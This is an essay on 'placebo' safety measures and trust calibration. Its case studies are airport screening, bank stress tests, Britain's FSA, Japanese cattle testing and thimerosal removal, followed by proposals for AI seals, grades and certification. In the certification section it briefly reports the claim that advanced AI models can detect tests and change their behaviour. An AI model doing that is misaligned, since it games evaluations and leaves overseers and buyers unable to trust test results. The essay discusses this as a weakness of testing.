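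The study could also miss the placebo effect that Aviram describes, for two reasons. First, people across the country heard about the new security law at the same time, so any nationwide reassurance would have raised passenger numbers at every airport, and a comparison between airports can't detect that. Second, airlines raised fares by about 2% after the government took over passenger screening, without a clear loss of passengers. Higher confidence could explain that, but so could other changes in the market.

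The study therefore casts serious doubt on the assumption that people who feel safer will use a product more, though it does not refute Aviram. Seven airports had a better solution, which provided the security without the inconvenience. Passengers there handed over their bags at the ticket counter, and staff screened the bags out of sight with no extra delay.

Baggage screening may also have caused deaths by leading some people to drive instead of fly, since driving is more dangerous. Blalock and colleagues estimated that people took 3.2 million fewer trips by air in the last quarter of 2002. At 2.7 flights per trip, that is about 8.6 million fewer boardings. Their earlier work linked each million fewer boardings to 15 more road deaths, which gives about 129 deaths. This estimate is very rough. It also applies the 6% fall to every trip that quarter, although Atlanta, Denver and many other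 airports began screening bags only around the end of December. It better describes the deaths from one full quarter of screening, before airports found ways to reduce the delays. Any lives that screening saved by preventing attacks would have to be subtracted, and nobody knows how many there were.

### Deception and exposure

A placebo law often depends on a false belief. Aviram says people don't realise they misjudged the risk, so they credit the law with making them safer. A government that relies on this is deceiving its citizens, even if for their benefit. Doctors face a similar problem with placebo pills, but a patient can choose another doctor.

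The hospital could tell mothers truthfully that abduction is extremely rare and that the bracelet's alarm makes it slightly rarer. Most would probably still find the bracelet comforting. But if a government said that its AI seal involved no testing and existed to make people feel better, the seal would no longer reassure them. A useful test of whether a measure deceives people is therefore whether it would still reassure them after an honest explanation.

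A measure that comforts some people may also harm others. *Punishment as Placebo* (2025) asks whether criminal punishment that fails to reduce crime might still have value because it makes Americans less afraid. Unlike a bracelet, which does a baby no harm, a prison sentence takes years from somebody's life. Likewise, if a seal reassures managers about a biased hiring tool, the harm falls on applicants.

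Governments are also poor judges of when the public needs a rule that reassures people without reducing risk. Politicians who get credit for calming a fear have a reason to call it exaggerated, and so do companies that want to sell the product people fear. If they are wrong, the rule will reassure people who had good reason to be afraid.

Finally, people may find out that a rule was a placebo. Suppose a placebo mark persuades the wary patients to switch from the symptom guide to the app for 1,000 uses a year, and they keep checking half the time. The mark prevents 25 uncaught errors a year. After two years, a journalist reveals that it meant nothing. The wary patients go back to the guide, and so do users who had trusted the app before the mark existed and who account for another 2,000 uses a year. If those earlier users stay away for a year, 50 more errors go uncaught, which cancels the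 gains of both years.

How much trust people withdraw after such a discovery is uncertain. In the bacterial infestation experiment, people were more disappointed with bad systems that were certified than with bad systems that were not, which suggests that a false assurance could leave them trusting a product less than if nobody had vouched for it. They might also stop believing accurate seals from the same government.

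## Confidence and risk as aims in banking, food and vaccine safety

Governments used safety measures to protect public confidence long before AI, and the results of some are known. American and European regulators published stress tests of banks during the financial crisis. Japan tested every animal slaughtered for beef, and American health officials asked manufacturers to remove a preservative from vaccines. Britain gave its financial regulator a legal duty to maintain confidence, then removed that duty.

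### Two bank stress tests

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to pay back. If a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and other debts, and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession.

Confidence matters more in banking than in most fields because panic can cause harm. Even a sound bank may collapse if all its depositors want their money on the same day, since the bank has lent most of it out. Calming depositors can therefore make a bank safer, whereas trusting a symptom checker does not improve its diagnoses.

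In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks would survive their mortgage losses. In February the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest. Regulators designed it to help restore confidence, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, which led the test, described its aim as reducing risk. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), he said the objective was to ensure that the banks could absorb losses even in a worse recession than people expected.

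The regulators estimated how much each bank would lose over two years in such a recession. They assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans, more than American commercial banks had lost in any two-year period since 1921, including the Great Depression. A bank passed if its remaining capital would be at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and its common shareholders' money at least 4% of them. GAO found that the assumed loan losses were higher than such a recession would normally cause, though many observers thought the recession itself was too mild.

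Ten of the 19 banks failed the test, with a total shortfall of $74.6 billion. They had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to provide it if private investors would not. Nine did so. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, received $3.8 billion from another Treasury programme, so the fund set up for the test closed without spending anything. Across all 19 banks, common shareholders' capital rose from 5.3% of risk-weighted assets to 8.3% during 2009, which meant they could survive much larger losses.

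Confidence also rose, but it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the test. The price of insurance against a bank's default is a good measure of how risky investors think the bank is. The average annual cost of insuring $100 of debt at 12 of the tested banks had already fallen from $6.14 at the start of March to $4.21 at the start of May, a week before the results came out. By the start of June it was $2.45. Bank shares had also risen by about 54% in the two months before May, and they rose another 15% during May. Investors may have expected good results, or they may have been responding to something else, such as the Federal Reserve's decision in March to buy far more bonds.

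The test may have reduced confidence at first. The cost of the insurance rose from $3.28 to $6.14 in the month when the Treasury announced the test, and some officials told GAO that the three-month wait for results may have added to the uncertainty. The best evidence that the results helped is that American banks sold $63 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2009, up from $0.2 billion in the first. These sales suggest confidence because investors were free not to buy, even though the banks that failed the test had to seek money.

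European regulators tested 91 banks the following year. CEBS, the committee of supervisors that coordinated the test, wrote in *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) that the test's objective was to assess whether the banks could absorb shocks. The Mail & Guardian reported in *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010) that the results were meant to show investors that banks did not need more capital.

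| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Shortfall as a share of all tested banks' risk-weighted assets | About 1% | About 0.025% |
| Results for each bank | Published | Published |
| Who would fill a shortfall that investors would not | US Treasury | National governments |

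The American test found a shortfall about 40 times as large as the European test did, relative to the size of the banks. But European governments had already put about €170 billion into the tested banks, so this difference alone does not show that the European test was too easy. Events in Ireland are better evidence that it was.

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the stress tests in July. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reports that their shares rose on the news and that Allied Irish had €352 million more capital than it needed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to a rescue by the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, and both banks were waiting for some of the money.

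### Why the European test missed Ireland's problems

Allied Irish passed the European test partly because the test counted capital that banks had not yet raised, as long as they had announced their plans to raise it before July. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the bank passed on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. If the test counted the whole sum, the bank would have been about €7 billion short without it, twice the shortfall that the test found in all of Europe.

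The test also left out the possibility that a European government would default, although investors were worried about this. euinside's *These stress tests stress* reports that Vítor Constâncio, vice-president of the European Central Bank, explained the omission by saying it would be contradictory to assume that a country would fail when the EU had just set up a fund to prevent it. The test did assume that government bonds would lose some value, but applied these losses only to bonds that banks held for trading.

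Constâncio's explanation comes closest to showing how a wish for confidence can weaken a test. Officials who publicly test for a disaster admit that it could happen, which may alarm investors. If they leave the disaster out, the test doesn't measure the risk that investors fear most. A regulator who cared only about losses would have had less reason to leave it out, and could have tested for it in private.

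CEBS did not test liquidity either, meaning whether a bank could find enough cash if depositors and lenders withdrew their money, as they did from the Irish banks in the autumn. To its credit, CEBS disclosed this omission and warned that the results were no reason for complacency.

The two tests also differed in whether the government could clearly afford to support the banks that failed. The Treasury had money ready for any American bank that failed, and nobody seriously doubted that it could pay. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, which exposed the government to their losses, and by late 2010 investors doubted that it could afford them. Some observers told GAO that publishing a bank's weaknesses could start a run if there was no public fund to support the bank. A regulator without such a fund therefore has good reason to set an easy test, even if she cares only about preventing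 harm.

The economy may explain as much as any of this. The American banks' loan losses in 2009 were 38% lower than GAO's estimate of what the test had assumed for that year, because the economy recovered sooner than in the test's scenario. A much easier test might have looked almost as good. Ireland was in the middle of a property crash, which would have exposed the weaknesses of any test.

Two tests are too few to measure how much each difference between them contributed. But both published results for each bank, which rules out the popular explanation that the American test worked because it did so. American regulators also wanted to restore confidence, yet they failed more than half of the banks, so that aim cannot explain the difference on its own. The American test met the conditions of Carpenter and colleagues' approval model, which are real tests and a real veto, and money was also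 available to fix the problems it found.

Ireland later tried something closer to the American approach. In March 2011 its central bank told four banks to raise €24 billion, and the rescue loans ensured the money was available. When Europe ran its next test that July, TheJournal.ie reported that all three Irish banks tested had passed again. This time the government had already committed to covering the shortfall. The new European authority that ran the test still had no power to make banks raise capital.

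### Britain's market confidence objective

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a duty to promote confidence in calm times as well as in a crisis. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave it four objectives: "maintaining confidence in the financial system", improving public understanding of finance, protecting consumers and reducing financial crime. Parliament added financial stability as a separate objective only in the *Financial Services Act 2010*.

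By then confidence had collapsed. In September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock to withdraw their savings, the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, from the MPs who scrutinise financial policy, found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to stop the bank from endangering the financial system. A year later the government put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to save it, and by December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion.

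The official inquiries mostly blamed things other than the confidence objective. The chairman's foreword to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes the regulator's mistaken belief that financial markets were stable, political pressure for "light touch" regulation, and the danger that a regulator responsible for both customer treatment and bank safety would neglect safety when times were good. It does not list the confidence objective among the causes.

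The report gives examples of the light touch. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the FSA supervised banks with only a fraction of the staff and other resources that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size. The FSA also rewarded firms it considered well run by supervising them less intensively, which it called a "regulatory dividend". RBS received one in 2006 and another in 2007. Under rules agreed after the crisis, a bank like RBS would need capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal times. By the same measure, RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007.

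Other inquiries add to the doubt. In 2010, HM Treasury's *A new approach to financial regulation* said that perhaps the most obvious failing was that no institution watched the financial system as a whole. The Joint Committee on the draft Financial Services Bill (2011), a group of MPs and peers, noted that countries with very different regulatory systems had suffered crises on a similar scale. The confidence objective may still have done some harm. The FSA ranked risks by how much they threatened its statutory objectives, and in a boom, when confidence is high, a bank's thin capital may not look like much of a threat to it.

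The strongest criticism came when the government proposed to keep confidence as an aim. Its draft bill would have split the FSA in two and given the new Financial Conduct Authority the overall objective of protecting and enhancing confidence in the financial system. HSBC supported this, arguing that confidence was the only way to make markets function well. The Joint Committee replied that the objective could encourage the regulator "to conceal or ignore weaknesses that might disturb confidence". It wanted "justified confidence", and thought this would follow if the regulator concentrated on making markets work well. The FSA asked for an objective based on fair, efficient and transparent markets.

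The government gave way and changed the objective to "ensuring that the relevant markets function well" in HM Treasury's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2012). The regulator's more specific aims became protecting consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and promoting competition. A separate authority took over the supervision of banks, with the single objective of promoting their safety and soundness, according to the *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP*.

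Whether a regulator aims to maintain confidence or reduce risk could matter when it has to do something alarming. In 2007 RBS took part in a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving little more than two folders and a CD of information from it. The takeover played a significant part in RBS's failure. The Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* calls for a regulator willing to step in "even if it might cause some destabilisation in the short-term". An official told to maintain confidence might have hesitated to block the deal, because doing so would have revealed doubts about one of Britain's largest banks. But she could also have reasoned that the collapse of RBS would damage confidence far more. Her decision would depend largely on whether she was judged on confidence the next month or five years later.

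We can't tell whether the new objectives have made British banks safer, because capital rules became much stricter and supervision intensified at about the same time. Pressure for light-touch regulation has also partly returned. Mondaq's *Parliament committee says financial regulators are too risk averse* reports that a 2023 law gave both new regulators a secondary objective of promoting growth and international competitiveness. A House of Lords committee has since complained that they are too cautious to achieve it.

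### Japan's cattle tests

Japan has been strict about beef safety. In September 2001 it confirmed its first case of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain and is always fatal. Household purchases of beef fell by more than half that autumn.

The health ministry first planned to test cattle aged 30 months or more, the usual age limit in Europe. But consumers were frightened, and farmers often could not prove how old an animal was. From 18 October the ministry tested all cattle slaughtered for food, whatever their age.

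Japanese officials often promise both *anzen* (safety), which experts can assess, and *anshin* (peace of mind), which people may lack even when the experts are satisfied. Testing all cattle was a good way to provide *anshin*, because anyone could understand that no untested beef reached the shops.

The testing added much less *anzen*. The test looks for abnormal proteins in an animal's brain, but these usually build up to detectable levels only in the last months before the animal falls ill, typically at four to six years old. An infected calf would almost certainly pass. Two other measures, which shoppers didn't see, protected people better. Slaughterhouses removed the brain, spinal cord and other risky tissues from every carcass, and the government banned the cattle feed that spread the disease.

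In 2004 the Food Safety Commission, an independent body that Japan had set up after the crisis, reviewed about 3.5 million test results and found no positives among animals aged 20 months or younger. The commission also estimated that all the infected beef Japanese people had eaten before the controls began would eventually cause 0.1 to 0.9 cases of the human disease. In 2005 it concluded that exempting the youngest cattle would raise the risk by a negligible to very small amount.

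Japan slaughtered about 1.2 million cattle a year. If we assume that one in eight was 20 months or younger and that each test cost $30, testing these younger cattle cost roughly $4.5 million a year. A country of Japan's size could easily afford this, but it was very expensive for the harm it prevented. Even if these tests had prevented one death every ten years, far more than the commission's estimate suggests, each life saved would have cost $45 million.

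The case for testing older cattle is stronger. These tests could find animals in the late stages of the disease, and they showed whether the feed ban was working. Two animals aged 21 and 23 months tested positive in 2003, which made many people doubt that a 30-month limit was safe. Researchers later failed to infect mice with tissue from either animal.

It is unclear whether the tests restored confidence. Japanese people went back to eating beef, but so did Europeans, whose governments tested only older animals. Some of the recovery in Japan would probably have happened anyway as the fear faded. But a series of scandals in which meat companies mislabelled their beef may have delayed the recovery while the government was trying to calm people, and without the tests it might have taken much longer.

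Ending the tests was much harder than starting them. Japan's national government stopped requiring tests for cattle aged 20 months or younger in August 2005, but local governments kept testing them all. The national government paid for these extra tests until 2008, and then local governments paid. None wanted to be the first to stop, because shoppers might then avoid beef from that area, though each might have been happy to save the money if all the others had stopped too. In 2013 the national government raised the age for required tests to over 48 months and asked all local governments to stop testing younger cattle on the same day, which they did. Japan stopped testing healthy cattle altogether in 2017.

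People had also learned from the policy that tested beef was safe, so it was natural to think that untested beef wasn't. An official who wanted to end the tests had to explain that testing young cattle had achieved little all along, which was awkward because the government had used the tests to reassure people for years.

The United States took the opposite approach when a company wanted to test more than the government required. Japan banned American beef in December 2003 after a case of BSE in Washington State. Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meat company, asked to test all its cattle to win back Japanese customers. The US Department of Agriculture refused because it thought that testing young, healthy animals would falsely imply that the meat was safer. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had the power to refuse. The department's scientific point was sound, but the refusal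 also suited larger meat companies, which did not want to have to pay for the same tests. A company should also arguably be free to sell tested beef to customers who want it, if it tells them honestly what the test can detect.

### Mercury in vaccines

The American decision on thimerosal shows another problem, which is that reassurance can sound like an admission. Thimerosal is a preservative containing ethylmercury, a form of mercury. It keeps bacteria from growing in vaccine vials, especially those that hold several doses. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration calculated that some babies could receive 187.5 micrograms of mercury from vaccines in their first six months. This exceeded the limit in one federal guideline but was below the limits in others.

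The guidelines covered methylmercury, the form found in fish. It leaves the body much more slowly than ethylmercury, but in 1999 researchers knew little about how babies' bodies processed ethylmercury. Officials had no evidence that the vaccines had hurt anyone, but they also had little research that could rule out harm.

On 7 July 1999 the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from vaccines as soon as possible. They wanted to reduce a possible risk, and they also worried that parents would stop trusting vaccines if it came out that officials had known about the mercury and done nothing. They told parents that not vaccinating was much more dangerous than the mercury. They also advised doctors to delay the hepatitis B vaccine, normally given at birth, for babies whose mothers did not carry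 the virus.

Manufacturers acted quickly, and by 2001 the routine vaccines for young American children contained only traces of the preservative thimerosal or none at all, except for some flu vaccines. This cut babies' exposure to mercury, but later research gives little reason to think it prevented any illness. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between thimerosal and autism. Autism diagnoses in California kept rising after its removal.

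The advice on hepatitis B caused some harm. Paul Offit, a paediatrician and vaccine researcher, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that about 10% of hospitals stopped vaccinating newborns altogether, even those at high risk. In Michigan, an unvaccinated three-month-old baby whose mother was infected died of hepatitis B. Officials had not told hospitals to stop vaccinating high-risk babies, but the urgent announcement about mercury was easy to misunderstand.

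It is harder to tell whether the decision preserved trust. National vaccination rates for young children stayed high in the following years, but schools require vaccines, so parents may vaccinate their children without trusting the vaccines much. Offit argues that the announcement frightened parents. Campaigners who blamed vaccines for autism treated the removal as evidence that officials were hiding something.

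A sensible parent might also have become more suspicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 5% chance that thimerosal is harmful, and expects officials to remove a harmful ingredient 95% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. When she hears that they are removing thimerosal, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. Telling her that it is harmless helps only if she believes that officials would go to this much trouble over a harmless ingredient. She may still trust the new vaccines more, because they no longer contain thimerosal, but trust the officials who approved the old ones less.

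Defenders of the decision can reply that secrecy might have been worse. The mercury calculation would have become public sooner or later, and its discovery by a journalist would have caused more distrust than an announcement. This seems right, but officials could also have published the calculation, explained how little they knew about ethylmercury and replaced the preservative gradually, without disrupting the hepatitis B vaccine. Nobody can know how parents would have reacted to that approach.

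As in Japan, a measure meant to reassure the public was hard to limit. In poorer countries, vials with several doses are cheaper and easier to store, so a worldwide ban on thimerosal would have made it harder to vaccinate children. In 2012 the Academy of Pediatrics supported the World Health Organization in opposing such a ban. But in 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., adopted a recommendation that Americans receive only flu vaccines without thimerosal, although the evidence that thimerosal was safe was far stronger by then than in 1999.

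### Comparing cases chosen with hindsight

Officials had good reason to care about confidence in all of these cases, because bank runs, unsold beef and missed vaccinations can do serious damage even when the fear behind them is exaggerated. The cases differ more in whether the measure found and repaired a real weakness. The American stress test did, and confidence was most clearly deserved afterwards in that case. Europe's stress test left out some of the main weaknesses, there was almost nothing for Japan's tests of young cattle to detect, and removing thimerosal from vaccines addressed a risk that was probably not real.

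Japan and the vaccine decision also do not fit neatly into the toy example of a regulator who must choose between visible and hidden measures. Japan's government paid for the visible tests as well as the hidden controls on feed and risky tissue. Removing thimerosal changed the vaccines themselves, and parents noticed only because officials announced it. The wish to reassure people did not clearly displace a better safeguard in either case, although the delay to the hepatitis B vaccine came close.

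Cases like these are a poor guide to how often such measures fail, because failures are more likely to be studied. Suppose governments take 100 measures to raise confidence, and ten end badly. If researchers study eight of those ten but only eight of the other 90, half of the published cases will be failures, although only one in ten measures failed. Deposit insurance, which promises to repay savers if their bank fails, is a confidence measure that has prevented many bank runs. It gets little attention because runs that never start don't get reported.

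Hindsight also makes decisions look better or worse than they were. The officials who removed thimerosal did not have the studies that later cleared it. If those studies had found harm, the same decision would now be seen as good judgement. Likewise, the American regulators did not know that the economy was about to recover.

Finally, none of the cases includes a direct measure of trust. Share prices, beef sales and vaccination rates reflect only what people did. In a better comparison, researchers would choose the measures before knowing the results, and record from the start both what people believed about the risk and what they did.

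## Rules that make trust follow reliability

If a measure can raise confidence without making anyone safer, lawmakers need a better target. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that policy should aim at trustworthiness and at evidence that helps people judge it.

### O'Neill's argument

O'Neill thinks trust benefits people only if they place it well. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with billions of dollars, and he stole the money. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) uses this case to explain why it would be "foolish to aim simply for 'more trust'".

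She would judge audits, inspections and similar checks by whether they make institutions perform better and whether they help everyone else decide whom to trust. Opinion polls measure neither. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but a patient has to decide whether to trust one particular doctor.

The evidence also has to be usable. Patients sign consent forms they often can't understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability but does not help the patient judge the treatment. In O'Neill's view, a doctor who explained the treatment simply and honestly might earn more trust, although the explanation would not meet the official standard.

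Her argument from declining trust is weaker, though her main point doesn't depend on it. In 2009 she said that checks on British institutions had multiplied for twenty or thirty years while trust declined, which suggested that the checks were the wrong remedy. But scandals could also explain such a decline, as she partly acknowledged, and by 2017 she was saying that polls showed little change in recent years.

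### The cost of leaving good systems unused

Supporters of rules that aim to raise trust can reply that a reliable system does no good if nobody uses it. O'Neill accepts this. One of her examples is parents who refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and so put their own and other people's children at risk. She would count their distrust as a failure, just like the trust Madoff's clients had in him.

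The remaining disagreement is whether evidence of reliability is enough. In the simulated AI market, people often decided for themselves even when they knew which system was good, so plain reassurance might have helped them.

Reassuring people does the least harm when they have no bad options to trust by mistake. If a country offers a single measles vaccine and it is known to be good, a campaign that just makes parents less afraid will mostly lead them to a better choice. AI products vary much more in quality, so a campaign to raise trust in AI in general would also raise trust in products that don't deserve it.

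### A test that separates reassurance from calibration

We can write a person's trust in a system as:

trust = a + b × reliability

Reliability is the percentage of answers that the system gets right, and trust is the percentage that the person expects it to get right. The number b is how much her trust changes when reliability changes. This is close to resolution as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes it. The number a is the part of her trust that does not depend on reliability. A perfectly calibrated person has an a of 0 and a b of 1.

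A reassuring measure raises a, while a calibrating one raises b. To tell them apart, researchers could randomly give people an AI that is right either 90% or 50% of the time, and show the measure to half of each group. The table gives invented results for an official seal that both systems carry and for a grade based on each system's accuracy.

| | Trust in the 90% system | Trust in the 50% system | a | b |
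|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 70 | 60 | 47.5 | 0.25 |
| Seal | 80 | 70 | 57.5 | 0.25 |
| Grade | 84 | 56 | 21 | 0.70 |

Without any measure, trust differs by 10 points between systems whose reliability differs by 40, so b is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The seal raises trust in both systems by 10 points, which leaves b unchanged. People then underestimate the good system by 10 points instead of 20, but overestimate the bad one by 20 instead of 10, so the average error is still 15 points. The grade reduces the average error to 6 points.

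The grade also lowers a. If b rose while a stayed the same, people would trust the bad system more too, so a good calibrating measure will usually lower a.

A survey would favour the seal, because average trust is 75 with the seal and 70 with the grade. Testing only the good system would not show which measure is better either, because both raise trust in it by a similar amount. Most of the experiments on AI seals described earlier had this weakness, because the researchers did not vary how good the AI was. Benk and Sokol explain that trust is appropriate when a system's trustworthiness causes it, so researchers usually vary trustworthiness and check whether reliance changes with it.

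The seal can still help some people. Someone who follows advice only when she expects it to be right at least 75% of the time would use neither system without the seal, and only the good one with it. But someone with a threshold of 65% would already use the good system without the seal, and adding it would lead her to use the bad one too. The grade leads both people to use only the good system.

These figures assume that the grades are correct. If the certifier swapped the two grades a quarter of the time and people responded to them as before, average trust would be 77 in the good system and 63 in the bad one. The value of b would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and it would be 0 if the certifier graded at random. An experiment on a real rule should therefore use the actual certifier's grades, including any mistaken ones.

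Testing should also take place outside the laboratory if possible. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers on trust calibration that they reviewed.

### Feedback and cheap checks

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a similar experiment with feedback as the measure. Students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For the first four, the researchers told the assistant to argue always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

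| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

If we treat these percentages as a measure of trust and the assistant's record as a reliability of 100% or 0%, feedback lowered a from 48 to 21 and raised b from about −0.10 to 0.46. The negative b could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that students without feedback did not adjust their trust to the assistant's record.

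Feedback did not help students spot individual mistakes. Those who had seen the assistant succeed four times were the most likely to give up a correct answer when it misled them. In an earlier experiment, which used questions students were unsure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of those who had received feedback.

In another experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet followed both assistants' advice equally often. This is a reason to record what people do as well as what they say.

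A rule could make feedback easier to get, for example by requiring a symptom checker to ask users a month later what their doctor found, and to show new users how often it had been right about similar complaints. Easy checks might also discipline developers, as they did in the *Trust or Check?* simulations.

But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback often comes late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never comes. A partial check can also mislead. If an app made it easy to confirm a drug's name but not the dose, users who found the names correct might wrongly trust the doses.

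### Grades, test results and certificates that expire

A grade can raise b more than a pass-or-fail seal because it distinguishes between products that pass. If a seal requires 75% accuracy, apps with 76% and 95% accuracy look the same to buyers, and the maker of the weaker one gains little by improving it.

People respond to grades, as they did to the coloured lights described earlier. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 102 people, who were also willing to pay more for products with better grades for data security and privacy. That would give makers a reason to earn better grades. Text labels produced more trust than picture labels, but people would pay more for products with picture labels. A regulator who wanted to raise trust might therefore choose a different label from one who wanted to reward better products.

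The experiment shows that people understand grades, but it doesn't show that real grades would be accurate. Grades would also have to be compulsory, or makers could leave off bad ones.

Published test results can raise b too, as the accuracy scores did in the simulated AI market. But a single score can hide important differences between results. O'Neill criticises school league tables that count exam passes as if passes in every subject were equivalent. An average accuracy score for a symptom checker has the same problem, because a missed cancer lowers it no more than a missed cold does.

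Incident reports cover what happens after a product goes on sale, but raw counts can mislead. An app with 100 serious errors in 10 million uses has 10 per million, while one with 20 in 100,000 uses has 200 per million. If a regulator publishes only the counts, the safer app looks five times worse. A firm that looks hard for errors will also report more than a careless one, so inspectors need to check for missing reports.

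AI products also change after testing. If an update at a random time of year makes an app unsafe, and the certifier retests the app once a year, the app will keep its certificate for another six months on average. Monthly tests would cut this to about two weeks. Withdrawing the certificate lowers trust only if users notice. Requiring app stores to remove the app, or hospitals to stop using it, may work better.

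### Limits on what sellers may claim

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead restricts the words that sellers use. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* describes two new offences, both concerning vehicles that are not officially authorised or listed as self-driving. The first is using protected terms to promote such a vehicle. The second is marketing it in a way that is likely to make users think it can drive itself without a person watching over it.

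Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that the first offence had no effect until ministers chose the terms it covers. They did so in July 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous". "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" are not on the list, but sellers who use them misleadingly can still commit the second offence. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), firms should check their marketing before 7 January 2027.

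Reserving the term "self-driving" for authorised or listed vehicles should raise b, because the term then becomes evidence of what a car can do. If any car maker could use it for a driver-assistance system, buyers would learn very little from it.

The rule also shows that aiming to raise trust doesn't always lead to empty reassurance. Its official aims include building public confidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of the minister's letter to a parliamentary committee. Yet its immediate effect should be to lower trust in cars that can't safely drive themselves.

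It is too early to know how well the rule works. Drivers also form beliefs from friends and online videos, which may matter more than advertisements. Like a seal, the protected terms show that a vehicle has met the legal standard but not how far it exceeds it. Similar rules for other AI products could reserve a phrase such as "clinically tested" for products that have passed a specified test.

### Making sellers pay for errors

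Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, mainly gives makers a reason to reduce errors. It can also help buyers tell good products from bad ones if it makes promises expensive to break. Suppose a firm promises to pay $10 for every wrong answer its app gives. The promise costs the firm an average of $1 per answer if the app is right 90% of the time and $4 if it is right 60% of the time. If both kinds of app sell for $3 an answer, only a firm with the better app can afford the promise, so the promise is evidence of quality.

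This works only if customers find out about wrong answers and can prove them. Liability may also discourage openness. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 proposal for certifying AI, warns that a firm which documents its system's weaknesses gives people who want to sue it evidence they can use, while a competitor that says little avoids this risk. So a liability law works better alongside a duty to report errors.

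### The 2026 certification proposal

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several of these designs. It argues that firms have little reason to do more than the law requires, because buyers and investors can't recognise better AI. In a survey it cites of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

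One proposal would have independent organisations certify AI at several levels. The certifiers would examine how a system affects people in practice, as well as how the underlying model performs on tests, and would keep checking the system after release. To reach the higher levels, a firm would need increasingly strong evidence that its system had benefited people.

This could raise b considerably, since the levels would depend on results and buyers could compare them. But a certificate at the lowest level might have the same faults as current tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong things, and that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour. Yet to keep costs down, they would base the lowest level largely on evidence that responsible firms already produce.

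Combining risks and benefits also needs care. One of their models is LEED, a rating system for green buildings that lets a good score in one area make up for a poor one in another. In a medical app, ease of use should not make up for dangerous advice. They do propose a minimum standard for risk, but the scheme would depend heavily on how strict that standard was.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as trustworthy. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues reviewed 43 research papers in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) and concluded that the term's meaning depends partly on who has the power to define it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want affected communities to help define the benefits, which is sensible but would slow certification.

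### Who pays the certifier

Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that certifiers must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and warn that firms could capture them. They recommend public-interest governance, independent oversight and checks that different certifiers reach similar results, but they do not say who would pay.

Another of their models is SOC 2, a standard for auditing how firms protect customer data. It spread without a law because large customers began to demand it from suppliers. But the supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor. The same arrangement would give AI certifiers a reason to be lenient, as it does for outside assessors under the AI Act. Customers would make this worse if they demanded a certificate without caring who issued it.

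A public body could instead collect a fee from every firm that sells the relevant kind of AI, assign each firm a certifier at random and pay the certifier the same amount whether the product passes or fails. Certifiers would then not lose customers for being strict. They might still be lazy, so the public body would need to retest some products and stop using certifiers who missed serious faults. Firms could also lobby it to keep the fee too low for thorough work. Large buyers could pay for certification directly, which would give them more control, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

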